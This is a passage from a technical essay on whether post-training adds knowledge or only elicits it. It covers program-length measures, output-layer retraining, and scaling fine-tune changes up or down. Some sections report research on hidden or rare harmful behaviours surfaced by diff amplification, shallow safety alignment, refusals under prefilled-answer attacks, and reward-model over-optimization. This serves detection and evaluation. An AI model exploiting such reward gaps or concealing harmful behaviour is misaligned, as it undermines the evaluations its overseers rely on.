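These results refute the claim that post-training can never add knowledge. The original hypothesis, that models learn "almost" everything in pretraining, is weaker and concerns what post-training usually does. The gap between pretrained and post-trained models also varies by task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares official pretrained models with the best results that post-trained models reach at the same training compute. The pretrained models come close on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but fall well short on hard mathematics problems and on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions.

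Researchers still disagree about whether the gains in mathematics are new ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that a model that matched OpenAI's o1-preview at reasoning after SFT on 1,000 examples must already have had the ability in its pretrained weights. Raghavendra and colleagues read steady improvement as evidence that a model did not learn everything in pretraining, but they allow that it may instead have learned to apply its reasoning more effectively.

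Test scores before training cannot show whether a model already has an ability, because a dormant ability can score as badly as an absent one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes looking at how quickly the model learns. Its measure, excess description length, adds up the bits needed to encode each training example just before the model trains on it, then subtracts the bits the final model would need for the same examples. The difference estimates how much predictive information the model absorbed from the data.

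Suppose a model needs 200 bits per example at the start of training and 100 at the end, and it trains on 1,000 examples. If training brings out an existing ability, the first ten examples might take 200 bits each and the rest 100, for an excess of 1,000 bits over what the final model would need. If the model has to learn the task from scratch, the number of bits per example might fall steadily from 200 to 100 over the whole run, for an excess of about 50,000 bits.

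### What a new output layer can recover

Another way to test the hypothesis is to allow only superficial changes and see how much of the benefit remains. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by changing its final choice of tokens without changing how it processes the text.

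Chen and colleagues froze a pretrained model, which computes logits Wh from its last hidden state h and output matrix W. They trained only an addition ΔW to that matrix, so the logits became (W + ΔW)h. They used the post-trained model's next-token probabilities as the target and minimised KL(post-trained‖modified). This training can make different words more likely, but the modified model still computes their probabilities from the pretrained model's representation of the text, h.

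| Model and test | Pretrained | New output layer | Post-trained (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, school mathematics | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama-2-13B, school mathematics | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B, truthful and informative answers | 23% | 55% | 71% |

Across the two models, the new layer recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics, 78% of the gain in truthfulness, and all of the gain on tests of toxic and harmful responses. It also brought the KL close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens of a response, where the chat models differ most from the pretrained ones, but a gap remained in later tokens. This is consistent with the shallow safety alignment that Qi and colleagues found.

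In one of the mathematics problems, a customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330. The pretrained model added the wrong numbers. With the new output layer, it set out the right steps in the chat model's style but gave the total as $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. The new layer had taught the model how to organise a solution but had not corrected its addition.

Chen and colleagues conclude that much of post-training is superficial and that reasoning depends on deeper changes. However, their test defines "superficial" by where the change is, not how large it is. A change to the output matrix counts as superficial, but it can be large, since that matrix has about 131 million weights in Llama-2-7B. A very small change elsewhere in the model might recover the rest of the mathematics gain and would still count as deep.

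Their results also support the forum post's concern about safety. When they trained the pretrained Llama-2-7B on LIMA's data, its rate of harmful responses rose from 0.66 to 0.84. A model can therefore take on an assistant-like style without becoming safer.

### The hypothesis as a claim about program length

Part of the disagreement comes from words like "knowledge", "superficial" and "sufficiently", which each side can interpret differently. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces these words with a quantity measured in bits.

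A task T consists of possible inputs, a probability for each input, and a rule that scores outputs. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems and the rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

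A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would presumably be very long, because it has to parse English, plan a solution and calculate. Conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest such program when it can also use a model's weights θ, which do not count towards its length. The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task:

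I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks have high complexity on their own but low complexity given a pretrained model.

Nobody can compute these minimum lengths in general. Proving that a program is the shortest would mean ruling out every shorter one, but some of those never finish running, and no general method can identify which. A working program does give an upper bound. If a 1,000-bit program reaches the target score, the conditional complexity is at most 1,000 bits, though a shorter program may exist even if a search hasn't found one.

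Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs of three kinds, which match the three usual arguments for the hypothesis:

- **Data.** The program contains some training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering. The model itself compresses the examples, so one to which it gives a probability of 1/1,024 takes only about 10 bits. Text that the model finds predictable is therefore cheap to include.
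- **Parameters.** The program contains a trained adapter, a small set of extra weights that it adds to the model. The method they used, LoRA, represents the change to a matrix as a product of two thin ones. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the smallest such adapter has 8,192 numbers, which take 131,072 bits (16 kilobytes) at 16 bits each.
- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt with instructions or examples, and leaves the weights alone.

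The length includes the Python script that runs the model, but not standard software libraries. It also leaves out the effort of finding the program, so a program can be short even if its small adapter took many examples and a lot of computation to train.

### How short the programs are

The researchers tested pretrained versions of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B on GSM8K, on IFEval and on translation from English to French, which they scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. Short programs made a large difference:

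| Model and task | Length of program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 7B, translation | no adaptation | 22.6 BLEU |
| Olmo3 7B, translation | 3,992 bits (0.5 kilobytes) | 34.4 BLEU |
| Olmo3 32B, GSM8K | 4,358 bits (0.5 kilobytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B, GSM8K | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |

Well over half of the 4,358 bits are the script, so the information specific to school mathematics would fit in a short paragraph. So few bits could hardly teach a model arithmetic and English, so the ability must have come almost entirely from pretraining. By contrast, the last six points on GSM8K took a program about 275 times as long, and even the longest programs did not improve much on 78.4%.

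Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples in the middle, and adapters at the longest. Earlier work had suggested that a model may need very little change. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that adjusting only 200 numbers, each spread randomly over all the weights, brought the language model RoBERTa to about 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026), a very small pretrained language model needed about 0.5% of its adjustable dimensions to learn to classify film reviews, while two small networks trained from scratch on other tasks needed 14% to 32%. This result covers only one language model and one language task.

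Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. With randomly initialised weights for Olmo3 7B, no program scored above 1.1% on GSM8K. With the pretrained weights, the best score was 67.6%, but reaching it took a program of about 5 million bits, or 0.6 megabytes. IFEval took about 3 megabytes. For SmolLM3 on GSM8K, the score levelled off only at about 6.2 gigabytes. With the post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits scored little better, and the researchers estimated that strong performance took less than a kilobyte.

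Post-training therefore made strong performance much easier to reach and also raised the best score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 on GSM8K. Part of the effect may be specific to these tests, because both models' developers had included the GSM8K and IFEval training data in post-training.

### How this changes the debate

For supporters of the hypothesis, LIMA's small dataset, small adapters and URIAL's prompt all show that a short program exists. For critics, the power law describes how the required length grows with the target score. Zhou and colleagues can be right that a few examples achieve a lot even if Raghavendra and colleagues are also right that more examples keep helping. The target score δ also specifies what LIMA's corollary left open with the word "sufficiently".

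The new version is harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not set a maximum program length or a minimum score, because they see no principled place to draw the line. They also cannot measure C(T_δ), the complexity without a model, so they have to assume that their tasks are complex. This matters because a short program can contain the knowledge itself. A list of 100 news events takes only a few kilobytes, but a model that learns them from the list did not already know them. The assumption is much safer for mathematics and translation.

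A short program for one task also does not show that a whole post-training stage was small. A general assistant has to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse harmful requests in many situations, without a separate program for each. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* takes a similar middle position, arguing that post-training brings out what a pretrained model can already do, but that simple methods, such as repeatedly training on narrow examples, cannot bring out all of it.

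Program length also shows that fine-tuning can change every weight while adding very little information, so the apparent size of an update can be misleading. Some methods compress the update to about one bit per weight, which is about 3 billion bits for SmolLM3. The entire GSM8K training set that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used takes only about 30 million bits, and anyone with the pretrained model, that data and the training code could reproduce the update.

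### Why unchanged effective rank does not settle it

*Timber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence of the hypothesis in the weights by computing the effective rank of weight matrices in seven pairs of pretrained and post-trained Llama and Qwen3 models. The effective rank hardly differed within each pair. One matrix in Qwen3-14B, for example, had an effective rank of 935 both before and after post-training. The paper infers that post-training largely preserves the directions in which a matrix acts, and with them the knowledge from pretraining.

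The inference fails because effective rank depends only on the singular values. A matrix that triples its first input and leaves its second unchanged has singular values of 3 and 1, and so does a matrix that does the reverse. Both therefore have an effective rank of about 1.75, but they compute different things. *GRRR* (2026) finds that, in the models it examines, SFT and reinforcement learning leave the singular values almost unchanged even when they produce models that behave differently.

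Altaf's random updates showed that a ruined model can also keep its effective rank. Across seven pairs of models, the real updates changed effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than random updates of the same size. The real updates therefore have some structure, but this isn't evidence that post-training is superficial. Altaf adds that none of this shows that post-training is deep.

Wu and colleagues partly reversed post-training by shrinking the weakest components of each update. This raised the average benchmark scores of all seven models, by up to 1.7 points. For Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose from 23.7% to 28.8%. In Altaf's tests of the same edit, it rose by less than one point. The set-ups differed, and with 198 questions the uncertainty is about three points either way, so a small benefit remains possible. The edit affects only about 1% of the update's energy,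 so even a reliable gain would be little evidence about what the other 99% does.

### Judging a change against what the task needs

A tiny change can be a complete success if the base model already has the intended ability, but even a much larger one may be too little if the model lacks it. The size of a change is therefore informative only if the developer has some estimate of how much change the task requires. The easiest way to get an estimate is to prompt the base model.

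The developer prompts the base model with an instruction and a few examples of the intended behaviour, then runs the same test as for the fine-tuned model. In Altaf's GSM8K tests, for instance, eight worked examples in the prompt brought the pretrained Qwen3-0.6B to within five points of the post-trained model, so most of the ability was already present before post-training.

| Base model with a good prompt | Fine-tuned model without it | Likely explanation |
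|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds after a small change | The small change was enough |
| Succeeds | Fails after a small change | Too little change, though the task needs little |
| Succeeds | Fails after a large change | Wrong change |
| Fails | Fails after a small change | Too little change for a task that may need a lot, or a poor prompt |

A prompt can also help the developer estimate how far the probabilities need to move. The developer takes good responses that the base model wrote with the prompt and computes their log-probability under the base model with the prompt, the base model without it, and the fine-tuned model without it. If the prompt raises the log-probability by 30 nats on average and training raises it by 2, training has produced about a fifteenth of a shift known to be enough. A smaller shift may be enough, because some of the 30 nats will reflect wording unrelated to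 the goal.

A prompt that works shows that a small amount of information is enough for the task, but like any program, it gives only an upper bound on what the task needs. If a prompt fails, a better one or a small amount of training might still succeed. Trying several prompts is worthwhile because in Lin and colleagues' tests of Llama-2-7B, plainly written examples scored 3.18 and the restyled ones in URIAL scored 4.33. But in Chen and colleagues' mathematics test, even URIAL recovered only 6% of the post-training gain for Llama-2-7B and 43% for Llama-2-13B, while a new output layer recovered 53% and 62%.

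When a prompt fails to produce a behaviour, a small training experiment can help check whether the model already has it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes an experiment that updates only a random fraction of the weights on clear examples of the behaviour. The researcher divides the resulting score by the score after updating all the weights, then repeats the test on similar models that probably lack the behaviour. The method is meant to detect hidden behaviours, and its hypothesis is that a model that already has one will recover more of the full score. For a developer, a high ratio after updating a small fraction of the weights would suggest that the task needs only a small change.

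The prompt must not supply the knowledge being tested. If it contains the news events that the questions cover, a good score shows that the model can read the prompt, but not how much training it would need to remember the events. The test must also match the goal. A prompted model that refuses most harmful requests may look safe enough, but if the goal is a model that refuses even when an attacker has written the start of its answer, the developer has to test the prompted model against that attack too.

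## What happens when the same change is scaled up or down?

A good prompt gives a rough idea of how much change a task needs. A more direct test is to scale the fine-tune's own change up or down, without retraining, and measure how the model's behaviour responds. If a larger change helps, the model had moved too little. If a larger change hurts, either the direction was wrong or the change was already large enough, and testing smaller changes can show which. If the fine-tune overshot, some smaller change beats both the base model and the fine-tuned one. If the direction was wrong, smaller changes do less harm, but none of them beats the base model.

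Let λ be the dose, so that λ = 0 is the base model, λ = 1 is the fine-tuned model and λ = 2 has twice the change. Three made-up fine-tunes show the patterns, using the earlier formula for the gain with curvature, gλ − ½hλ²:

| Dose | Too little (g = 1, h = 0.1) | Overshoot (g = 10, h = 20) | Wrong direction (g = −2, h = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +2.5 | −1 |
| 1 | +1.0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | +1.8 | −20 | −4 |

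At dose 1, the model that overshot scores the same as the base model, so anyone who tested only the finished fine-tune could conclude that training had done nothing.

### Scaling the weights

The simplest way to change the dose is arithmetic on the weights. Researchers often call the weight update θ₁ − θ₀ a task vector, where θ₀ is the base model and θ₁ the fine-tuned one. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) summarises earlier work in which adding such a vector made a model learn a task and subtracting it made the model forget. To go beyond the fine-tuned model, Zheng and colleagues computed

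θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀),

which is a dose of 1 + α. In 2024 they applied this to twelve public models trained with DPO or RLHF, using doses of 1.1 to 1.5. All twelve improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, by 0.3 to 4.5 points on the version that corrects for length.

In their controlled runs, which are more useful for diagnosis, they trained copies of one SFT model with DPO on different shares of the same 61,000 preference pairs. They then used a separate reward model to choose the best factor for scaling up each model's change from the SFT model. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4.

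| Share of preference data | After DPO | With a larger dose |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 8.7% | – |
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

Training on 5% of the data raised the win rate by only 0.4 points, which most developers would attribute to noise. Scaling up the same change added another 5.6 points, so the original change was in a useful direction but too small. A model trained on 20% of the data, with its change also scaled up, beat the model trained on all the data.

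The model trained on 40% of the data gained much less. Its answers grew much longer instead, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the length shortcut mentioned earlier. The evidence for that explanation is weak, because each row is a single training run and the model trained on all the data gained slightly more than the 40% model.

Scaling up the change did not help every kind of fine-tune. When the researchers extrapolated from a pretrained Mistral model through its instruction-tuned version, the reward fell. They suggest that SFT does not optimise for human preference, so more of it brings no benefit. But the reward would also fall if SFT had already moved the model about as far as it should go. They tried only doses above 1 on this pair, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

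The calculation also requires θ₀ to be the model that θ₁ was trained from. Extrapolating between instruction-tuned models that came from different pretrained models easily produced a model that no longer worked. Extrapolating between two versions of one model that developers had apparently trained separately gave no improvement. In such cases θ₁ − θ₀ is not the change that training made, so scaling it can't tell us anything about the training.

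### Scaling the log-probabilities

A researcher can also scale the change in the model's outputs and leave the weights alone. At each position, both models read the text so far, and the researcher samples the next token from

log p_λ = log p_base + λ (log p_tuned − log p_base) − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. In other words, each token's base probability is multiplied λ times by the factor by which training changed it, and then everything is rescaled. Running both models roughly doubles the time and memory that generation takes.

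This is easy to work out for the three-token example, where Ω = P(good) − P(bad) and the base model's Ω is zero.

| Model | Neutral | Good | Bad | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, dose 1 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.25 | +0.02 |
| C, dose 8 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.23 | +0.20 |
| B, dose 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 | −0.09 |
| B, dose 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| B, dose 2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.65 | −0.45 |
| B, dose −1 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.11 | +0.09 |

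Scaling C's change up eightfold makes the good token the most probable one, which shows that C had moved too little. Doubling B's change makes B worse, and halving it still leaves B worse than the base model, so B moved in the wrong direction. Reversing B's change, in the last row, raises Ω because the bad token becomes unlikely. But the good token also becomes less likely and most of the probability goes to the neutral token, so reversing the wrong change does not teach the model the right one.

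For models trained with a KL penalty, the dose has a second meaning. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, start from the known solution of that training problem. With reward r and penalty strength β, the ideal model gives a response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β ).

The log-ratio between this model and the starting model is therefore r/β plus a constant. Multiplying it by λ gives r/(β/λ) plus a constant, which is the solution for a penalty of β/λ. Doubling the log-ratio therefore approximates training with half the penalty on drift. The match isn't exact because the scaling works token by token and real training may stop short of the ideal solution.

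Zhu, Xie and colleagues tried a wide range of doses on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. As the fine-tuned model they used DeepScaleR, which other researchers had made from this base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics. For each new dose, they trained a copy of the base model for 200 steps to match the scaled probabilities.

| Dose | AIME 2024 accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens per MATH-500 answer |
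|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 30.0% | 80.2% | 4,699 |
| 0.5 | 38.3% | 83.7% | 3,734 |
| 1 (DeepScaleR) | 37.5% | 85.2% | 3,030 |
| 1.5 | 41.3% | 85.2% | 2,982 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 85.0% | 2,897 |
| 5 | 31.3% | 84.0% | 2,844 |
| 10 | 29.6% | 81.6% | 2,713 |

Accuracy is roughly level between doses of 1 and 2, then falls. The peak at 1.5 amounts to about one extra problem solved, since AIME has only 30 problems. The answers keep getting shorter up to dose 10. A developer would conclude that DeepScaleR had changed about enough if the goal was accuracy, but too little if the goal was short answers.

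The same researchers doubled the strength of the DPO change during generation. The length-corrected win rate rose from 20.2% to 28.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 25.2% to 36.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, but fell to 4.50% for both of the smaller models. Those two models also have identical uncorrected win rates, at 4.97%, which looks like a copying error, so their results deserve little weight.

### Effects too rare to see in ordinary samples

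A short training run can make a behaviour more likely but still too rare to observe. In *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, Aranguri and McGrath (2025) scaled up the change from training to make such behaviours observable.

One case compared OLMo 2 1B before and after RLVR, using a prompt that asked for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. The model before RLVR refused in all 50,000 samples, and the finished model complied about once in 100. After 5% of the training, the model still never complied in 50,000 ordinary samples. When the change was scaled up to a dose of 21, the same early model complied about once in 25. The direction was therefore already present after 5% of the training, although ordinary sampling did not reveal it.

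Llama 3.2 1B Instruct was also fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 samples. At a dose of 1.3, it did so about once in 30. An ordinary evaluation of a few hundred answers from the unscaled model would almost certainly miss this wrong change.

These rates describe the amplified model, not the one people would use. Aranguri and McGrath present the method as a way to discover behaviours and warn that it overestimates how common they are. The method works equally well for wanted behaviours. If a developer trains a model to admit uncertainty and it never does so in 200 answers, amplifying the change can show whether training moved the model in that direction at all.

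### Reading the direction from a single dose

Testing many doses requires sampling many responses. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) shows how to calculate from one batch of responses whether a slightly larger dose would make a behaviour more or less common.

Let P(λ) be the probability that a response shows some behaviour, such as a correct answer or a security flaw. P is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that show it. For one token at position k, let Δ_k be the amount by which training raised its log-probability. When the dose increases slightly, the token's log-probability changes at the rate Δ_k minus the average Δ_k over all tokens the model could have produced there. That average comes from the rescaling by Z. Adding up the positions and averaging over the responses gives

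d log P / dλ = E[ Σ_k ( Δ_k(y_k) − average Δ_k ) | the response shows the behaviour ].

A behaviour becomes more common if training boosted its tokens more than the alternatives. Reichherzer and colleagues count doses in the opposite direction, so their formula has the opposite sign.

At dose 1 the formula becomes simpler, because the average Δ_k at a position is then exactly KL(fine-tuned‖base) at that position. For correct answers, the slope is

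E[ Δ(y) − Σ_k KL_k(fine-tuned‖base) | y is correct ].

The probability gain on correct answers therefore has to exceed the total KL along the response, not just be positive. In the three-token example, the slope for C's good token is 0.077 − 0.001 = +0.076. For B, the slope is 0 − 0.111 = −0.111 for the good token and 0.588 − 0.111 = +0.477 for the bad one. These signs match what happened at larger doses.

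The slope is less reliable for predicting the effect of large changes in dose. Extrapolating C's slope from dose 1 gives a probability of 0.46 for the good token at dose 8, while the true value is 0.43. The slope declines between these doses because a token has less room to gain as it becomes more probable.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by estimating rare failures. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Failures were so rare that 2,000 samples usually contained none, so they reversed the fine-tune's change to a dose of −4.5, where 124 of 1,024 responses failed. They then used the slope there to predict the failure rates at doses 0 and 1.

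Across 41 such predictions, 37 came within a factor of three of the directly counted rate, for rates down to a few in 100,000. Counting failures directly at such rates can take hundreds of thousands of samples. This is good evidence that the slope can stay fairly steady over several doses, at least for short pieces of code written by one model. But the starting dose matters. When the researchers measured one unit further out, where failures were closer to saturation, only 6 of 35 predictions came within a factor of three.

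For a developer with a disappointing fine-tune, the sign of the slope matters more than its size. A clearly positive slope for correct answers means a little more of the same change would help, and a negative one means it would hurt. The formula applies to scaled log-probabilities, so scaled weights may behave differently. It also averages over correct answers, so if the fine-tuned model produces none, the researcher has to sample at a dose where they occur.

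### When a smaller dose works better

Altaf reports a likely case of overshoot in Qwen3-0.6B. When Altaf scaled down the model's post-training update in each weight matrix, by a factor that averaged 0.75, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.3% to 65.8%, a gain of 3.4 points before rounding (95% interval 2.4 to 4.5). The share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts also rose, by 2.7 points.

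On GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, the smaller dose lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, but the interval (−7.1 to +0.9) includes zero. The share of questions answered correctly at least once in four attempts rose by 7.5 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 14.3. Altaf made about thirty such comparisons and warns that chance alone would produce one interval that barely excludes zero. The GSM8K gain is too clear to be explained by chance.

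The result supports only the conclusion that post-training had gone too far for school mathematics. It does not show that the developers should have trained the model less, since they also wanted it to follow instructions, hold conversations and answer science questions.

Researchers can check the logic of the test by deliberately setting the learning rate too low or too high. In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained SmolLM-360M on 200 books in sequence. After each book, they kept only a fraction of the weight change, then measured how well the model predicted text from 50 other books. Shrinking the change improved the model at the three highest of four learning rates but made it worse at the lowest, which was below the best rate for keeping the whole change. This pattern is consistent with the test's logic if a low rate leaves each change too small and a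 high rate makes it too large.

Shrinking a finished change has a different effect from training with smaller steps. In another experiment, Baumann and colleagues trained GPT-2 on ten kinds of text, with 512 consecutive batches of each kind. Keeping the whole change after each block improved prediction by an average of 0.386 bits per token. Keeping 60% of the change improved it by 0.463 bits, while cutting the learning rate to 60% improved it by 0.412. The two methods agree to first order but differ in how each training step depends on the steps before it, and shrinking afterwards preserves more of that interaction.

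These gains built up over many rounds of training and shrinking, so shrinking a finished fine-tune once may help less. The benefit also depends on the training method. A single shrinking step restored a good deal of the performance lost on other tasks after SFT, but little after reinforcement learning, which had caused less forgetting.

### How far a straight line can go

Scaling assumes that the model changes sensibly along a straight line. There is some support for this in reinforcement learning. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's path during training. The line explained over 70% of the variation for more than 70% of the weights. For SFT on the same base model, the typical figure was around 40%.

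*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) describes the path in raw weights as curved, but finds that its main component grows almost in proportion to the number of training steps. Both can be true, because a path can curve even when a straight line explains 70% of its variation.

Even so, moving further in the same direction eventually makes the model worse. Wang and colleagues extrapolated from the weights at steps 0 and 300 of an RLVR run. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose until the equivalent of about step 900, which is a dose of 3, and then fell. They attribute the fall to small errors in the estimated direction, which grow with the dose, but curvature in the goal itself would produce the same peak. Extrapolating the logits instead of the weights raised the average over four mathematics and coding benchmarks from 44.8% with standard reinforcement learning to 46.7%.

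Scaled log-probabilities have their own weakness at large doses. Suppose training raised an irrelevant token's probability from one in a million to one in 100,000, a tenfold increase that nobody would notice. At dose 6, the scaling applies that tenfold increase six times, multiplying the original probability by a million. Before rescaling, the token then has as much weight as the base model's whole vocabulary. Text from a very large dose can therefore become incoherent even if the main change was good.

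Scaling a change down can also mislead if the two models are far apart. Baumann and colleagues moved step by step from SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct to versions of it with long SFT on mathematics, and found no sharp drop in performance. They did find severe drops between Qwen2.5 models and their Qwen2.5-Coder descendants, whose updates are about as large as the weights. After that much training, a bad result at half the change is weak evidence about whether the direction was right.

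Rounding can erase the difference between a dose of 1 and a dose very close to it, just as it erases small training steps. When Altaf shrank an update very slightly and stored the result in bf16, rounding erased 88% of the intended change.

The most informative doses are therefore moderate ones on both sides of 1, such as 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5. If the fine-tune hardly changed the model, much larger doses are reasonable, as with C. A steady trend through several doses is much stronger evidence than one collapse at the most extreme dose.

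### One dose, several effects

Scaling multiplies everything that training changed, so if training had both good and bad effects, scaling improves some results and worsens others. Zhu, Xie and colleagues, for example, added one trainable layer to an SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained that layer with DPO, and varied the strength of its effect during generation. They evaluated the model on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10, with separate scores for the opening question and the follow-up.

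| Dose | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | MT-Bench, opening question | MT-Bench, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT model) | 5.4% | 7.43 | 7.01 |
| 0.5 | 14.2% | 8.17 | 7.53 |
| 1 | 25.7% | 8.21 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 30.7% | 8.48 | 5.94 |
| 2 | 31.0% | 8.51 | 5.58 |

The model had changed too little for MT-Bench's opening questions, where scaling the change up kept improving scores, but too much for the follow-ups, where half the change would have scored better. Averaging the two scores would produce a peak at a scale of 0.5 and hide this conflict, which no single scale can resolve.

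Scaling up a change can improve one measure while only moving the model further along a trade-off. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) studies models that learned to write code through reinforcement learning. Mixing the weights of trained models traded correct programs against efficient ones, and extrapolating well past the trained models continued the same trade-off. With a 7-billion-parameter model, going too far in one direction mostly produced badly formatted answers.

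The judge's bias towards long answers can distort this test too. For the DPO model that Zheng and colleagues trained on 10% of the data, the larger dose increased the raw win rate by 12.0 points but the length-corrected rate by only 5.8. About half of the apparent improvement was associated with longer answers. A researcher should track side effects such as length, refusals and formatting at every dose, because a score that rises with one of them may reflect the judge's bias.

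When a researcher tries many doses, the best score may also be partly luck. Suppose five doses are equally good, and the researcher tests each on a different set of 200 questions with accuracy near 50%. On average, the highest-scoring dose will look about four points better than it really is. Zheng and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing the dose on one set of prompts and reporting results on another.

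### Comparing doses between fine-tunes

A dose is a multiple of one particular change, so the same dose can produce very different amounts of change in different models. Aranguri and McGrath needed a dose of 21 for a model that had completed 5% of its training, but only 1.3 for the model trained on medical advice. They recommend smaller doses as training goes on, because the gap between the original and fine-tuned models grows.

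Reichherzer and colleagues use KL divergence from the base model as a common scale. They trained six fine-tunes of one model, three towards a security flaw and three away from it. The failure rates followed quite different curves when plotted against the dose, but the curves nearly coincided when plotted against KL, over a roughly ten-thousandfold rise in the failure rate. All six fine-tunes concerned the same prompt and flaw, so the agreement may not extend to fine-tunes with different goals.

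In the example with three tokens, C at dose 8 has a smaller KL from the base model than A at dose 1 (0.085 nats compared with 0.111), even though eight doses sounds far more drastic than one. Both raise Ω by 0.20. To find out which of two training runs has the better direction, a developer should pick doses that bring both models to the same KL, then compare their scores.

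## Would more training have helped?

Scaling up a finished change shows the effect of going further in the same direction, but real training can change direction. A developer who saved checkpoints during the run can trace the path the model took and judge whether it was still improving when training stopped.

### Reading a run's path

At each checkpoint, the developer measures the training reward on held-out prompts, an independent score for the real goal, and KL(checkpoint‖base) on the checkpoint's own responses. They then plot the reward and the independent score against KL. For SFT, the loss on held-out examples can replace the reward, with a falling loss counting as a rising reward.

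| Training reward | Real goal | KL from base | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Rising | Too little training so far |
| Rising | Falling | Rising | Wrong target |
| Rising | Flat | Rising | The gain does not carry over, or the goal score is too noisy to show it |
| Flat | Flat | Rising | Weak signal, so the model drifts |
| Flat | Flat | Near zero | Optimisation fault, or no signal at all |

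KL distinguishes the last two rows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without changing either score. If KL is near zero, the likely causes are a learning rate that is too low, updates lost to rounding, and identical rewards for every response.

More training rarely fixes a weak signal. Reward models that Gao and colleagues trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons gave no better result than making one.

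### Where the goal stops rising

If the reward and the goal score are both still rising at the last checkpoint, a little more training would probably have helped. It is harder to tell how much more, because the goal score can start to fall while the reward keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues measured this using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then took a language model that had already been through SFT, optimised it against a small reward model, and scored the results with the large one.

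They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-n leaves the weights alone, but it still changes which responses users see, and its KL from the base model is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gain in the goal:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

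Here α reflects how quickly the goal improves at first and β how quickly the improvement fades. Each method has its own values. The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, and for reinforcement learning it is α − β − β ln d, which gives:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak, d* | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | βd* |
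| Share of that gain at half the distance | 75% | 85% |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | 2d* | about 2.7d* |

A reinforcement learning run that stops at half the ideal distance, which is a quarter of the ideal KL, already has about 85% of the available gain. If such a run has achieved almost nothing, stopping slightly too soon is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

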